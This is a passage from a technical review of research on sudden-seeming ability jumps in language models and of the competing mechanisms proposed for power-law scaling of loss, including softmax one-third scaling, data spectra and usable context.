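The predicted square-root dependence is a good test of the model. Lubana and colleagues trained transformers on an artificial language of entities and properties, and the jump came later when there were more properties, which broadly agrees with the prediction. Their horizontal axis was also the amount of training, so applying the model to network size requires a further assumption, such as that larger networks retain more of the links they see.

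In a finite set of entities, the rise is rounded and sharpens as the set grows. *From Approximation to Emergence* distinguishes such finite-size transitions from jumps that a metric creates and from the formation of a new mechanism inside the network. The jump in $p^L$ has no such threshold. It is a smooth curve, however steep, for any fixed answer length.

### Easy and hard questions

Wu and Lo proposed that an average can stay flat because two trends cancel out, a pattern they observed in real language models. They divided the 14,042 questions of MMLU into ten groups by difficulty. As training compute increased, performance on the easiest questions rose, fell, and then rose for good, while performance on the hardest fell at first and then rose. The following invented scores show how these trends could produce a jump.

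| Model | Easy questions | Hard questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 30% | 20% | 25% |
| Medium | 40% | 10% | 25% |
| Large | 35% | 15% | 25% |
| Very large | 55% | 35% | 45% |

One of their hard questions suggests why performance might fall. It asks where heat *doesn't* flow from, according to the second law of thermodynamics. Smaller models assigned an average probability of 18% to the correct answer and 29% to an answer that would be correct without the "doesn't". A model that improves at physics before it learns to account for negation would get worse at this question.

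Wu and Lo suggested double descent as the explanation for the curve on the easy questions, but their evidence is mainly that its shape matches. Scaling studies of language models generally don't show double descent, so this explanation needs another test.

Part of the pattern could also come from the sorting. They ranked the questions by how well the below-threshold models did on them, then plotted trends for those same models. If those models happened to guess well on a question, it would count as easy, and it could seem to get harder once models stopped making the same guess. Ranking the questions with one set of models and plotting the trends for another would reduce this problem.

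They used the two trends to forecast MMLU scores and predicted the rise, which a standard S-shaped fit missed. But they chose the position of the threshold by eye from the full curve, so the forecast wasn't made entirely in advance. The cancelling trends also don't explain why both groups improve after the flat stretch.

### Luck between training runs

A mean score of 0.35 can arise when every training run scores 0.35, or when 35% of runs score nearly 1 and the rest nearly 0. The average for the rats that learned to press a lever was ambiguous in the same way. Most scaling studies have a different problem, because they train only one model of each size.

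Suppose a task is all or nothing, and the chance that a run learns it is 10% at the smallest of five sizes, then 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. A researcher who trains one model per size has a 57% chance of seeing a clean jump, with failures up to some size and successes at every larger one. The jump would look like a threshold, even though the chance of success rose by the same amount at every step.

To look for this effect, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained 200 small transformers at each of many sizes, changing only the random seed between networks of the same size. The networks learned to add numbers with up to 35 digits, and the researchers tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the scores formed two clusters, one near zero and one much higher. As the networks grew, the most common score jumped from the low cluster to the high one.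 But the share of runs with more than 20% accuracy mostly rose gradually, and so did the average score of those runs.

There was also a sudden change, but at a smaller size. The high cluster first appeared when networks had three layers, or two attention heads per layer in the experiments on width, but most runs fell in it only at larger sizes. A researcher with one run per size could therefore correctly conclude that the task needs a minimum size but greatly overestimate that size.

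The clusters also remained under a continuous metric, the highest loss on any token in the answer, so all-or-nothing grading of long answers can't be their only cause. In a second task, counting, the mean score fell and then rose as networks got wider. The dip came from a fall in the share of runs that succeeded, while the successful runs kept improving throughout.

Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost far too much, so Zhao and colleagues took Alibaba's pretrained Qwen2.5 models, reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, and trained them further on mixtures of news and MMLU questions. They repeated this 80 times for each mixture. When 10% of the data came from MMLU, the test scores of the models with 0.5 billion parameters formed two clusters, one near 0% and the other at 25% or above. The models with 1.5 billion parameters all scored around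 25% or better. The loss on the test also formed two clusters, while the ordinary training loss formed one.

Guessing gives 25% on MMLU, so a score near 0% means a model failed to produce valid answers. The models therefore differed mostly in whether they had learned the multiple-choice format, not in whether they knew the material. Resetting two parts of a trained model also differs from training one from scratch, because every run inherits most of the same knowledge.

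Baherwani and colleagues studied complete training runs of Pythia at five sizes, with ten different seeds for each size. They tested four simple abilities: copying a string, repeating a word fragment seen earlier, continuing a numbered list, and working out which of two people a sentence refers to. The probability of the correct token typically stayed very low and then jumped between two saved versions of the model. The jump happened at different times in different runs, and never happened in some small models. It happened earlier on average in larger models, and all ten runs at each size from 160 million parameters up learned to copy the string.

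This shows how chance could produce a threshold in model size. Every Pythia model trains for the same 143,000 steps. If small models usually need more steps than that to acquire the ability, most of them will finish training without it, while larger models will nearly always acquire it in time. Training the small models for longer should then move the threshold to smaller sizes.

Probability can exaggerate a jump, but Baherwani and colleagues also intervened on the suspected cause by copying later attention patterns into earlier versions of the model. This matters because behaviour can change suddenly while the mechanism behind it develops gradually (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). Even within the copying task, different strings jumped at different times, so an average over many strings would look smoother than any one of them.

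### What fine-tuning reveals

Fine-tuning is further training on examples of one task. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that it makes an ability appear in weaker models, and that more examples move the jump further. They described performance as flat until the pre-training loss $\ell$ falls below a point $E$, and then rising in a straight line:

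$$\text{performance} = A\max(E-\ell,\,0) + B, \qquad E = k(\log D)^{a} + C$$

Here $B$ is the score before the ability appears, $A$ is the slope afterwards, and $D$ is the number of fine-tuning examples. The other constants come from fitting the results. To predict when the ability will appear without fine-tuning, they set $D$ to the small number of examples a user would put in a prompt.

They fitted this formula using only 3-billion-parameter versions of OpenLLaMA, which scored at or near chance, and checked it against models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. All four predicted thresholds were within 0.1 of the true loss. Without the stronger 3-billion-parameter versions, they could still predict the jump on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using models trained with about a quarter of the compute needed to reach it. For CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday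 knowledge, and CoLA, which tests grammar, they needed models trained with about half of the compute needed to reach the jump.

The formula can predict a jump without identifying its cause, and Snell and colleagues say they don't know why fine-tuning shifts the jump. The shift is evidence against a strict limit on capacity, because fine-tuning wouldn't help a model with too few layers to solve a problem. But fine-tuning could raise the probability of each token, strengthen the weakest of several skills, or increase the share of runs that succeed, so the shift alone can't distinguish between these explanations. Fine-tuning on one component skill at a time would be more informative.

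Each cause has a more specific sign that researchers could look for.

| Main cause of the jump | Observation that would favour it |
|---|---|
| All-or-nothing scoring | Loss per token falls smoothly through the jump, and accuracy stays close to $p^L$ |
| Composition of skills | The component skills improve smoothly, and their product gives the combined score |
| Percolation | The jump moves with the square root of the number of properties |
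| Easy and hard questions | Before the jump, trends on separate questions run in opposite directions |
| Chance between runs | Runs of one size form two clusters, and the share in the higher one grows gradually |
| Too little capacity | No run succeeds below a certain size, even after fine-tuning |

More than one of these explanations can apply to the same ability, and researchers have run only some of these checks on any given ability. A dash in the next table means none of the studies above included that check.

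| Ability | Continuous metric | Many runs per size | Separate questions | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Jump remains | Two clusters, in partly reset models | Opposite trends | Jump moves to weaker models |
| Arithmetic, multiple choice | Jump remains | – | Opposite trends | – |
| Arithmetic, written answers | Smooth in GPT-3 | Two clusters, in small transformers trained only on addition | – | – |
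| Questions in Persian | Smooth | – | Opposite trends | – |
| CommonsenseQA | Jump remains | – | – | Jump moves to weaker models |
| GSM8K and CoLA | – | – | – | Jump moves to weaker models |
| Copying a string | Jump remains | Jumps at random times | Timing varies | – |

MMLU has had the most tests, and the results suggest a mixture of causes. Its jump still appears with continuous metrics, so scoring alone doesn't explain it. Zhao and colleagues' clusters and the effect of fine-tuning suggest that learning the answer format explains part of the jump. It can't explain all of it, because Wu and Lo still found a jump with a metric that uses only the probabilities of the available options and so isn't affected by failures to produce a valid answer.

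The evidence that complete training runs differ by chance comes from much smaller models than the ones that started the debate. GPT-3's arithmetic improved suddenly at 13 billion parameters, about 30 times the size of the largest Pythia model that Baherwani and colleagues tested.

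## Power-law scaling: mechanisms that give the same line

The loss on general text usually falls smoothly as models grow, even while particular abilities seem to jump. It follows a power law, which is a straight line on logarithmic axes, so the exponent is the only feature to match. At least six mechanisms can produce such a line. Some depend on a power law already in the data, while others produce one from data that has none. The derivations below omit the irreducible loss.

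### The tail of the data spectrum

In a linear model, the data vary along many directions, which we can rank from the largest eigenvalue to the smallest. Suppose the eigenvalue of direction $k$ is $k^{-(1+a)}$ and the correct answer depends equally strongly on every direction. Each direction that the model misses then adds its eigenvalue to the loss. A model with $N$ features captures the $N$ largest directions at best, which leaves

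$$L(N) \approx \sum_{k>N} k^{-(1+a)} \approx \int_N^\infty k^{-(1+a)}\,dk = \frac{N^{-a}}{a}$$

The exponent depends only on the data. If $a$ is 0.5, a model with 100 features has a loss of about 0.2, and one with 10,000 features has a loss of about 0.02.

Bahri and colleagues derived scaling laws of this kind, as did Maloney, Roberts and Sully in *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (2022). Maloney and colleagues passed artificial data with a power-law spectrum through random features. The resulting spectrum followed the power law only up to the number of features or the number of training examples, whichever was smaller. With plenty of features and $T$ examples, the missing tail is therefore about $T^{-a}$, so data and model size have the same exponent.

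Stopping gradient descent early gives a different exponent. The time needed to learn a direction is inversely proportional to its eigenvalue, so after time $t$ the model has learned roughly the first $t^{1/(1+a)}$ directions. Replacing $N$ with that number gives a loss of $t^{-a/(1+a)}$. With $a = 0.5$, the exponent is 1/2 for model size but 1/3 for training time.

All this assumes a spectrum that already follows a power law, as the spectrum of natural images does. *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (2026) studies how such a spectrum changes as data pass through random projections and nonlinear layers.

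### The same sum with skills

In 2023 Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed that a network learns many separate skills, each of which it either has or lacks. Suppose the frequency of skill $k$ is proportional to $k^{-(1+a)}$, the network learns the most common skills first, and the number it can hold is proportional to its size. The loss is then the total frequency of the skills it lacks. This is the same sum as in the previous derivation, with frequencies in place of eigenvalues, so the exponent is again $a$.

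The two models share the same algebra but learn differently. In the linear model, the error along each direction shrinks gradually, as $e^{-2\lambda t}$ for eigenvalue $\lambda$. In the skill model, the error on each skill stays at its starting value and then drops to zero. This difference isn't visible in the total loss. With $a = 0.5$, the linear model's total loss is about $1.4\,t^{-1/3}$. If a skill with frequency $p$ takes a time of $1/p$ to learn, the skill model's total loss is about $2\,t^{-1/3}$. Any fit would absorb the 1.4 or the 2 into its constant. To tell the models apart, researchers have to look at the loss on individual examples, just as they had to look at individual rats' curves instead of group averages.

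The two models also differ when researchers train on a fixed data set until learning stops. In the regression, each example provides some evidence about every direction, so $T$ examples are enough to learn about $T$ directions, and the loss is $T^{-a}$. In the skill model, each example helps the network learn only one skill. If the network has to see each skill a fixed number of times, $T$ examples cover only about $T^{1/(1+a)}$ skills, and the loss is $T^{-a/(1+a)}$. With $a = 0.5$, the data exponent would be 0.5 for the regression and 0.33 for the skills, even though both have a size exponent of 0.5.

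*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have proved versions of the skill account for several simple learners, including one that learns many sparse parity tasks occurring at different frequencies.

For training time, the frequencies don't even need to follow a power law. Suppose the loss from feature $i$ fades at a rate equal to its frequency $p_i$, so that the total is the sum of $p_i e^{-p_i t}$. If the frequencies fall exponentially with rank, as $e^{-ci}$, we can turn the sum into an integral over $p$:

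$$L(t) \approx \frac{1}{c}\int_0^1 e^{-pt}\,dp \approx \frac{1}{ct}$$

Frequencies that fall linearly to zero give $1/t^2$ in the same way. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) checks both cases against exact sums over a finite list of features and finds fitted exponents of 0.98 and 1.98. In the exponential case, the total frequency of the features beyond the first $N$ is proportional to $e^{-cN}$, so a network that simply drops the rarest features would follow a power law in training time but not in model size.

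### Data with few dimensions

Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan argued in 2020 that the exponent depends on the data's intrinsic dimension, $d$, which is the number of ways the data vary. Photographs of a turning head may have a million pixels each, but they vary in only a few ways, such as the angle of the head and the direction of the light.

Suppose a network with $N$ parameters divides the space of possible inputs into about $N$ equal regions and fits a sloping plane to the correct answer in each. A region is about $N^{-1/d}$ wide. If the correct answer varies smoothly, the plane's error grows as the square of the width, and the squared error as its fourth power, so

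$$L(N) \propto N^{-4/d}$$

Halving the loss takes 4 times as many parameters with 8 dimensions and about 1,000 times as many with 40. A network that could fit only a constant in each region would have an exponent of $2/d$.

This account partly overlaps with the spectral one. We can build a smooth function from waves, and in $d$ dimensions there are about $f^d$ waves with up to $f$ cycles in each direction. If the waves beyond $f$ contain a share of the function's variance proportional to $f^{-4}$, the first $N$ waves leave a loss proportional to $N^{-4/d}$. This loss is again the tail of a power-law spectrum, so the intrinsic dimension may be a reason for the spectrum.

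### How far back a model can look

Cagnetta and colleagues derive a data exponent from two properties of text. The first is how quickly the connection between two tokens weakens with the distance between them. For each distance $n$, they make a table of how much more or less often each pair of tokens occurs at that distance than it would by chance. They assume that the strongest signal in the table falls as $n^{-b}$. A table based on $P$ tokens of text has random noise of about $1/\sqrt{P}$, so the signal is detectable only up to the distance at which it equals the noise:

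$$n^{-b} = P^{-1/2} \quad\Rightarrow\quad n^* = P^{1/(2b)}$$

The other property is how much a longer context helps. Even a perfect model has some uncertainty about the next token, and they assume that the avoidable part of this uncertainty falls as $n^{-g}$ when the model can use $n$ earlier tokens. Using $n^*$ tokens therefore gives

$$L(P) \propto (n^*)^{-g} = P^{-g/(2b)}$$

For example, if $b$ is 1 and $g$ is 0.3, a hundred times as much text lets the model use context from ten times further back, which halves the loss. Researchers can measure both numbers without fitting the learning curve, so this prediction has no free parameters.

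This explanation assumes that the model learns to use the context within reach so quickly that its remaining mistakes there hardly matter. Cagnetta and colleagues expect this assumption to fail for shallow networks and for models with fixed features, which need far more examples as the context gets longer. Two networks trained on the same text could therefore have different exponents.

### The slow end of softmax

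The remaining mechanisms don't need a power law in the data. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found one such mechanism in the combination of softmax and cross-entropy (*Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*). A network that has to give one answer nearly all the probability needs large logits. Suppose the network already ranks the answers correctly and only has to increase the typical size of its logits, $B$.

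On most inputs the top answer is well ahead, and the loss is tiny once $B$ is large. The loss comes mainly from near-ties, where the top two answers would differ by less than about $1/B$ if we divided all the logits by $B$. If near-ties occur at all closenesses, the share of inputs in this group is proportional to $1/B$. The loss is then $c/B$ for some constant $c$, its slope is $-c/B^2$, and gradient descent gives

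$$\frac{dB}{dt} = \frac{c}{B^2} \quad\Rightarrow\quad B = (3ct)^{1/3} \quad\Rightarrow\quad L = \frac{c}{(3ct)^{1/3}} \propto t^{-1/3}$$

Halving the loss takes eight times as much training time, where time is the sum of the learning rates so far. This sum is proportional to the number of steps if the learning rate is constant. The details of the data affect $c$ but not the exponent. The law holds only in an intermediate period, when $B$ is already large but still far below the value that would match the correct probabilities.

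Liu and colleagues tested this by training a one-layer network with 128 possible answers to imitate another network. When the correct probabilities were nearly even, the loss fell roughly exponentially. When they were sharply peaked, the loss fell roughly as $t^{-1/3}$ and $B$ grew with an exponent of 0.38, close to the predicted 1/3. With weight decay, the loss in some runs still fell as $t^{-1/3}$ even though $B$ hardly grew, so even the toy model can produce the right exponent without the growth that the derivation relies on. Liu and colleagues think the weights in those runs were changing direction instead of size, which the derivation doesn't cover.

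Kühn, Thelge and Rosenow (2026), in *A Boundary-Layer Mechanism for One-Third Scaling in Online Softmax Classification*, pointed out that scaling up the logits never changes which answer has the highest one. A network that learned only by scaling up its logits would never have given a wrong answer. They solved a one-layer classifier that learns from a few fresh examples at a time, which makes the gradient noisy. The noise keeps the weights pointing slightly in the wrong direction, so the network misclassifies some inputs near the boundary between two answers. With a constant learning rate, both the loss and the error rate fall as $t^{-1/3}$.

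The two exponents are equal but have different causes, and changing the learning rate over time makes them differ. If the learning rate falls as $t^{-\gamma}$, with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, the loss exponent becomes $(1-\gamma)/3$ and the error exponent becomes $(2+\gamma)/6$. With $\gamma = 0.5$, these are 0.17 and 0.42. Any explanation in which progress depends on the sum of the learning rates predicts that the loss should fall more slowly as the learning rate is lowered. The faster fall in the error rate is more distinctive, and Kühn and colleagues observed it in simulations.

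They also worked out the total error when the softmax mechanism operates on many sub-tasks with frequencies proportional to $k^{-(1+a)}$. The exponent for the total is the smaller of 1/3 and $a/(1+a)$. If $a$ is 0.2, the error on each sub-task still falls as $t^{-1/3}$, but the rare sub-tasks limit the total to an exponent of 0.17. If $a$ is 2, the softmax is the slower part and the total has an exponent of 1/3. In the first case, a researcher who saw only the total would find the exponent expected from the data and miss the softmax mechanism.

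In *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate*, Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore (2026) extended the argument to softmaxes inside a network, such as those in attention. Their toy model has one softmax that selects information and another that gives the answer. The loss fell as $t^{-1/3}$ when at least one of the two had to become sharply peaked, and could fall much faster when neither did. They also proved that squared error and many other losses give the same exponent as cross-entropy. The law depends on near-ties between the top two answers. If the data kept the gap between those answers above some minimum $\delta$, the loss would be about $e^{-\delta B}$, $B$ would grow only as the logarithm of time, and the loss would fall as $1/t$. Researchers could run a fairly specific removal test by removing the near-ties from a small network's training data and checking whether the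 exponent rises from 1/3 to 1.

### Crowded features

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, studied a power law in network width. Their toy model, like the one in which Henighan and colleagues found double descent, compresses many rarely active features into a small number of dimensions, $m$, and then reconstructs them. The features' directions overlap, so reading one feature picks up a little of the others.

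Two random directions in $m$ dimensions have an average squared overlap of $1/m$. If we rotate the axes so that one direction lies along the first axis, the overlap is the other direction's component along that axis. The squares of that direction's $m$ components add up to 1, and because the direction is random, they all have the same average, $1/m$. The loss depends on squared errors, so it should be proportional to $1/m$.

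They trained the model on 10,240 features, with frequencies that fell exponentially, linearly, or as a power law. When the network stored the features in overlapping directions, the loss was close to $1/m$ in all three cases. By changing only the weight decay, they could switch the same toy model to a second mechanism, in which it stored only the most common features. The loss was then close to the total frequency of the missing features, as in the skill model, and it followed a power law only when the frequencies did.

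The frequencies can matter even when the features are crowded. Only about $m^2/2$ directions fit into $m$ dimensions with overlaps as small as these, so the remaining features interfere more. For frequencies proportional to $k^{-\alpha}$, Liu and colleagues found that the exponent is about 1 until $\alpha$ reaches 1.5, and about $2(\alpha-1)$ beyond that. They explained the two extremes but not the switch between them.

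Overlap also causes less error if the network can filter out the interference. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) show this with two features that share a single dimension. As the features become rarer, a decoder that sets negative values to zero can recover both almost perfectly, while every linear decoder misses at least half of each feature's variance. The $1/m$ law therefore needs an argument about the decoder as well as the geometry. Liu and colleagues argue that the decoder in their model, which also sets negative values to zero, doesn't change the exponent.

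To compare this law with a graph of loss against parameters, we have to convert width into parameters, which changes the slope. In a small transformer with a large vocabulary, most parameters are in the token embedding table, so the number of parameters grows as $m$ and the exponent is 1. In a transformer with a fixed number of layers, the number of parameters eventually grows as $m^2$, so the exponent is 1/2. If the number of layers grows in proportion to the width, the number of parameters grows as $m^3$, and the exponent is 1/3, provided that the loss due to limited depth falls at least as fast as $1/m$.

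Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that the errors of different layers partly average out, leaving a loss inversely proportional to the number of layers. They propose that current language models form a universality class, with exponents of 1/3 for training time and 1 each for width and depth. On this view, changing the data mostly changes the constants in front of the power laws, whereas in the spectral and skill models it changes the exponent.

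### Six ways to get one-third

An exponent of 1/3 is common in this literature, but it doesn't identify a mechanism. Each of the six can produce it.

| Mechanism | Horizontal axis | What gives an exponent of 1/3 | A change that should alter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data spectrum | Model size | Eigenvalues that fall as $k^{-4/3}$ | Making the spectrum steeper |
| Skills | Model size | Frequencies that fall as $k^{-4/3}$ | Making rare skills more common |
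| Data dimension | Model size | 12 dimensions | Adding an independent way for inputs to vary |
| Usable context | Amount of data | $b = 0.75$ and $g = 0.5$ | Shuffling distant parts of the text |
| Peaked softmax | Training time | Any data with enough near-ties | Removing the near-ties |
| Crowded features | Model size | Depth that grows in proportion to width | Keeping the depth fixed |

The last column is more useful than the exponent, because most of these changes should have little effect on the exponent under the other mechanisms. But some changes would affect several mechanisms. For instance, adding a way for inputs to vary would probably change the spectrum too.

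### Random walks with no power laws

To get data without power laws, Barkeshli and colleagues made a graph of 8,192 nodes and joined randomly chosen pairs with 53,292 links, giving each node about 13 neighbours on average. A random walk on this graph starts at a node and repeatedly moves to a random neighbour. The sequence of visited nodes serves as a text, with each node as a word. The nodes all appear about equally often, whereas real text has a few very common words and many rare ones. The correlation between two steps of the walk falls exponentially with the number of steps between them.

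The loss of two-layer transformers trained to predict the next node fell as a power law in both model size and amount of data, with mean exponents of 1.03 and 0.75. The squared error of the power-law fit was about a seventh of that of the best exponential fit for model size, and about a twenty-fourth for data. The exponential was the only alternative tested, so the results don't rule out other curves that flatten gradually.

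A power law in the amount of data is less surprising here than it sounds. Barkeshli and colleagues calculated the loss of a learner that simply counts how often each node follows each other node. Its estimates contain sampling noise, and after $D$ steps of the walk the excess loss is about

$$\frac{2E - n}{2D}$$

where $E$ is the number of links and $n$ the number of nodes. For this graph it is about $49{,}000/D$. Plain counting therefore already gives a power law, with an exponent of 1. The transformers' data exponent of 0.75 and the whole of their scaling with size still need another explanation.

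These results show that neural scaling does not require power laws in the data, but word frequencies could still determine the exponent for a model trained on ordinary text.

Barkeshli and colleagues also trained transformers on data between random walks and real text. They generated this data from small transformers with one or two layers, and from a bigram model, which chooses each token based only on the one before it. The table gives the mean exponents for two-layer transformers trained on each kind of data.

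| Training data | Size exponent | Data exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Real text | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Text from a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Text from a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text from a bigram model | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Random walk, 8,192 nodes, power-law links | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Random walk, 8,192 nodes | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| Random walk, about 1,000 nodes | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Random walk, 50,000 nodes | 2.44 | 1.36 |

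The size exponent rises as the text gets simpler, but nearly all of the rise comes in the step to the bigram model. Bigram text keeps the uneven word frequencies of real text but loses any dependence on context before the previous word. Its size exponent is close to that of the 8,192-node random walk, which has no uneven frequencies. So the lower size exponent of real text may have more to do with its longer-range structure than with its word frequencies. Giving the graph a few highly connected nodes, so that the number of links per node followed a power law, also changed the exponents fairly little.

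The size of the graph mattered much more. Three graphs without power laws gave size exponents from 0.67 to 2.44, which is hard to reconcile with a single fixed exponent for every kind of data. The softmax mechanism also predicts an exponent of 1/3 for data, because each run went through its data once, so more data meant more training steps. None of the random walks had a data exponent close to 1/3. Perhaps the mechanism doesn't apply, since a walk has a fixed set of equally likely next nodes instead of one answer that narrowly beats another. Crowded features could explain a size exponent near 1 in narrow transformers, where the embedding table has most of the parameters, but not one of 2.44. Data dimension doesn't help explain the results either, because Barkeshli and colleagues see no obvious smooth space in which a sequence of separate nodes could lie.

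The exponents also depend on how researchers train and fit the models. When Barkeshli and colleagues trained on real text with a longer context, larger batches and a more conventional rule for scaling starting weights and learning rates with width, the size exponent was 0.35 instead of 0.50. The random-walk results required a careful search for good training settings, and the exponents changed with the range of sizes fitted. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest that finding the best training method for each size might remove the power law in model size altogether, because small models often fail to learn things they have the capacity to represent.

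They note that the spectral account could still be partly right. A network might develop a power-law spectrum in its internal activity even when its data has none, and that spectrum could produce the power law in the loss. They leave measuring the spectrum of that activity for future work.

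## Power-law scaling: which mechanism operates in language models

Two of these mechanisms, both dating from February 2026, make precise but conflicting predictions about language models. If usable context determines how fast the loss falls, the exponent depends on the text, and is below 0.2 for the two text collections researchers have measured. If a peaked softmax determines it, the exponent is 1/3 for any text with enough near-ties. Halving the loss above its floor would take 8 times as much training with an exponent of 1/3, but 42 times as much data with an exponent of 0.185.

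### An exponent predicted from text

Cagnetta and colleagues tested the usable-context theory on TinyStories, a collection of short stories by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The theory predicts an exponent of $g/(2b)$, where $g$ describes how much a longer context helps and $b$ describes how connections between tokens weaken with distance. They measured $b$ by counting pairs of tokens. There are far too many possible contexts to measure $g$ by counting, so they trained language models on the text and measured how the loss fell as the number of preceding tokens increased.

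| Text | $b$ | $g$ | Predicted exponent | Fitted exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.173 to 0.185 |
| WikiText | 0.94 ± 0.16 | 0.265 ± 0.016 | 0.141 ± 0.025 | 0.147 to 0.161 |

The last column gives 95% intervals from GPT-2-style transformers, with separate models trained on each of the eight smallest amounts of data. Nobody adjusted the predictions to match these learning curves.

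The predictions depend on trained models as well as the text, because $g$ depends on how the models' loss varies with the length of the context. The test isn't circular, because $g$ doesn't depend on how the loss varies with the amount of data. Other kinds of model gave similar results for $g$, including Mamba, which isn't a transformer.

The evidence is better for the rough size of the exponent than for its dependence on the text. In WikiText, the connection between tokens weakens with distance in two stages. Cagnetta and colleagues estimated $b$ from six distances in the first stage, up to 32 tokens, and $g$ from only three context lengths. The two predicted exponents differ by 0.044, with a combined standard error of about 0.028, so the predictions for the two texts are barely distinguishable.

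A second test used curve collapse. A model's loss after seeing $n$ tokens of context has its own learning curve, and the curves for different values of $n$ are far apart. According to the theory, dividing the amount of data by $n^{2b}$ and multiplying the loss by $n^g$ should make them coincide. They nearly did for the GPT-2-style models. On TinyStories, the collapse got worse when Cagnetta and colleagues moved $b$ outside its error range or $g$ outside 0.31 to 0.34, though they judged this by eye. They had measured both exponents separately beforehand, so the collapse could easily have failed. The result supports the claim that more data mainly lets a model use tokens from further back.

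One model, a small transformer in the style of Meta's open Llama models, deviated. It gave the sharpest collapse on TinyStories with $b$ between 0.6 and 0.7. A value of 0.65 would imply an exponent of 0.25, but the model's overall learning curve was still compatible with 0.185. No single value of $b$ fits both results well, and Cagnetta and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy.

The experiments were also small. Even with the most data, the usable context was only a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences. Commercial models train on trillions of tokens and can accept contexts of more than 100,000 tokens. Cagnetta and colleagues say the most pressing question is whether usable context still limits the loss at that scale.

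### One-third in released models

Supporters of the softmax explanation started with models that other people had trained. In February, Liu and colleagues measured the loss of several Pythia models at 13 points during training and fitted a power law plus a floor. Their theory requires the correct probabilities to be sharply peaked, and text seems to meet this condition. According to an earlier estimate of the irreducible loss, the average uncertainty about the next token is at most 1.69 nats, equivalent to choosing among about five equally likely tokens out of a vocabulary of 32,000.

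The fitted exponents in the next table are close to 1/3. Chinchilla here means the set of models that Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained in 2022 to find the best balance between model size and data. Besiroglu and colleagues later refitted the same results. OLMo-2 is another family of openly released models.

| Models | Fitted exponent | Horizontal axis |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, four sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters | 0.31 to 0.37 | Sum of learning rates |
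| OLMo-2, 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters | 0.35, 0.30 and 0.36 | Sum of learning rates |
| Chinchilla, original fit | 0.28 | Amount of data |
| Chinchilla, refit | 0.37 | Amount of data |

All the Pythia models had seen the same number of tokens at any given step, but they used different learning rates. If progress depended mainly on the number of tokens, their curves should line up best when plotted against steps. They lined up better against the sum of the learning rates. After Liu and colleagues subtracted each model's floor, a single line on logarithmic axes accounted for 98% of the variation when they used this sum, compared with 93% when they used steps. This is modest evidence that the speed of training limits these models more than the amount of data does. It doesn't single out softmax as the cause, because in many other theories of slow training, progress also depends on the sum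 of the learning rates.

Liu and Gore combined this law with their laws for width and depth. If the exponents for data and model size are both 1/3, the lowest achievable loss above the floor falls with compute with an exponent of 1/6, so halving it takes 64 times the compute. The Chinchilla results agree with this. Barkeshli and colleagues got 0.16 from the same data by fitting the loss with a neural network instead of an assumed formula. This agreement supports the two exponents but not any particular explanation of them.

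The evidence for the separate width and depth laws is weaker. Liu and Gore acknowledge that the Pythia models cover a narrow range of sizes, and they fitted three constants to results from only six models. They fixed the exponents at the predicted values in their main fits, so these fits can show that those values are acceptable but not that they are better than others. The Chinchilla models cover a wider range. In the Farseer models, which they also used, width and depth always grow in the same proportion, so the results can't separate the two laws.

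### From the output layer to attention

A language model has one softmax at its output and another in each attention head. The softmax in an attention head turns the head's scores for earlier tokens, which are also logits, into attention weights.

The February paper attributed the slow training to the output softmax, whose logits must keep growing for the loss to keep falling. In Pythia, the logits grew at about the predicted rate at first, then stopped while the loss kept falling with an exponent near 1/3. Liu and colleagues suggested that the output weights were by then changing direction instead of size, as they had seen in the toy model when they added weight decay. The suggestion was reasonable, but they used it to reconcile the theory with a failed prediction and had no separate evidence for it in Pythia.

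In September, Liu and colleagues (a partly different team, with Sara Kangaslahti) tested another possibility. In their toy model with two softmaxes, the one that holds back training can be identified by its logits, which keep growing as the cube root of training time, while the logits of a softmax that has finished learning level off. They then looked for this pattern in real models. In Pythia-12B, the spread of the logits in the more sharply focused attention heads grew at about the predicted rate late in training, while the spread in the output layer levelled off. Two smaller Pythia models and OLMo-2-13B behaved the same way, although OLMo-2-13B's most sharply focused heads were in early layers.

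They also trained a new 160-million-parameter Pythia model to reproduce the raw logits of a finished one, using squared error, so the output softmax played no part in training. In the February paper's one-layer toy model, removing the softmax made the loss fall exponentially unless the data contained a power law. The same would be expected in Pythia if the output softmax were the only cause, but the late part of the new model's loss curve still fell with an exponent of about 1/3. The output logits levelled off, while the logits in some attention heads kept growing.

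The September results left the exponent unchanged but attributed it to attention rather than to the output probabilities. No one could have spotted the mistake from the loss curves, because a peaked softmax gives the same exponent wherever it is in the network. The location matters for speeding up training. In February, Liu and colleagues suggested that future models might avoid producing probabilities for the whole vocabulary at once. If attention is the slow part, that change alone wouldn't fix it. The September paper instead suggests building some structure into attention so that it doesn't have to learn to focus so sharply.

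The evidence that the power law comes from attention is weaker than the evidence against the output softmax. Liu and colleagues compared the growth of the attention logits by eye with a line of slope 1/3, rather than fitting an exponent. Their removal test was a single run with 12 checkpoints, and they also chose by eye where the late part of the curve began. The run shows that the output softmax can't be the only cause, but they left attention unchanged, so they didn't test whether changing it would change the exponent. A more direct test would be to give a new model the attention patterns of a trained one, much as Baherwani and colleagues did to restore missing abilities, and check whether its loss falls faster than the cube root allows.

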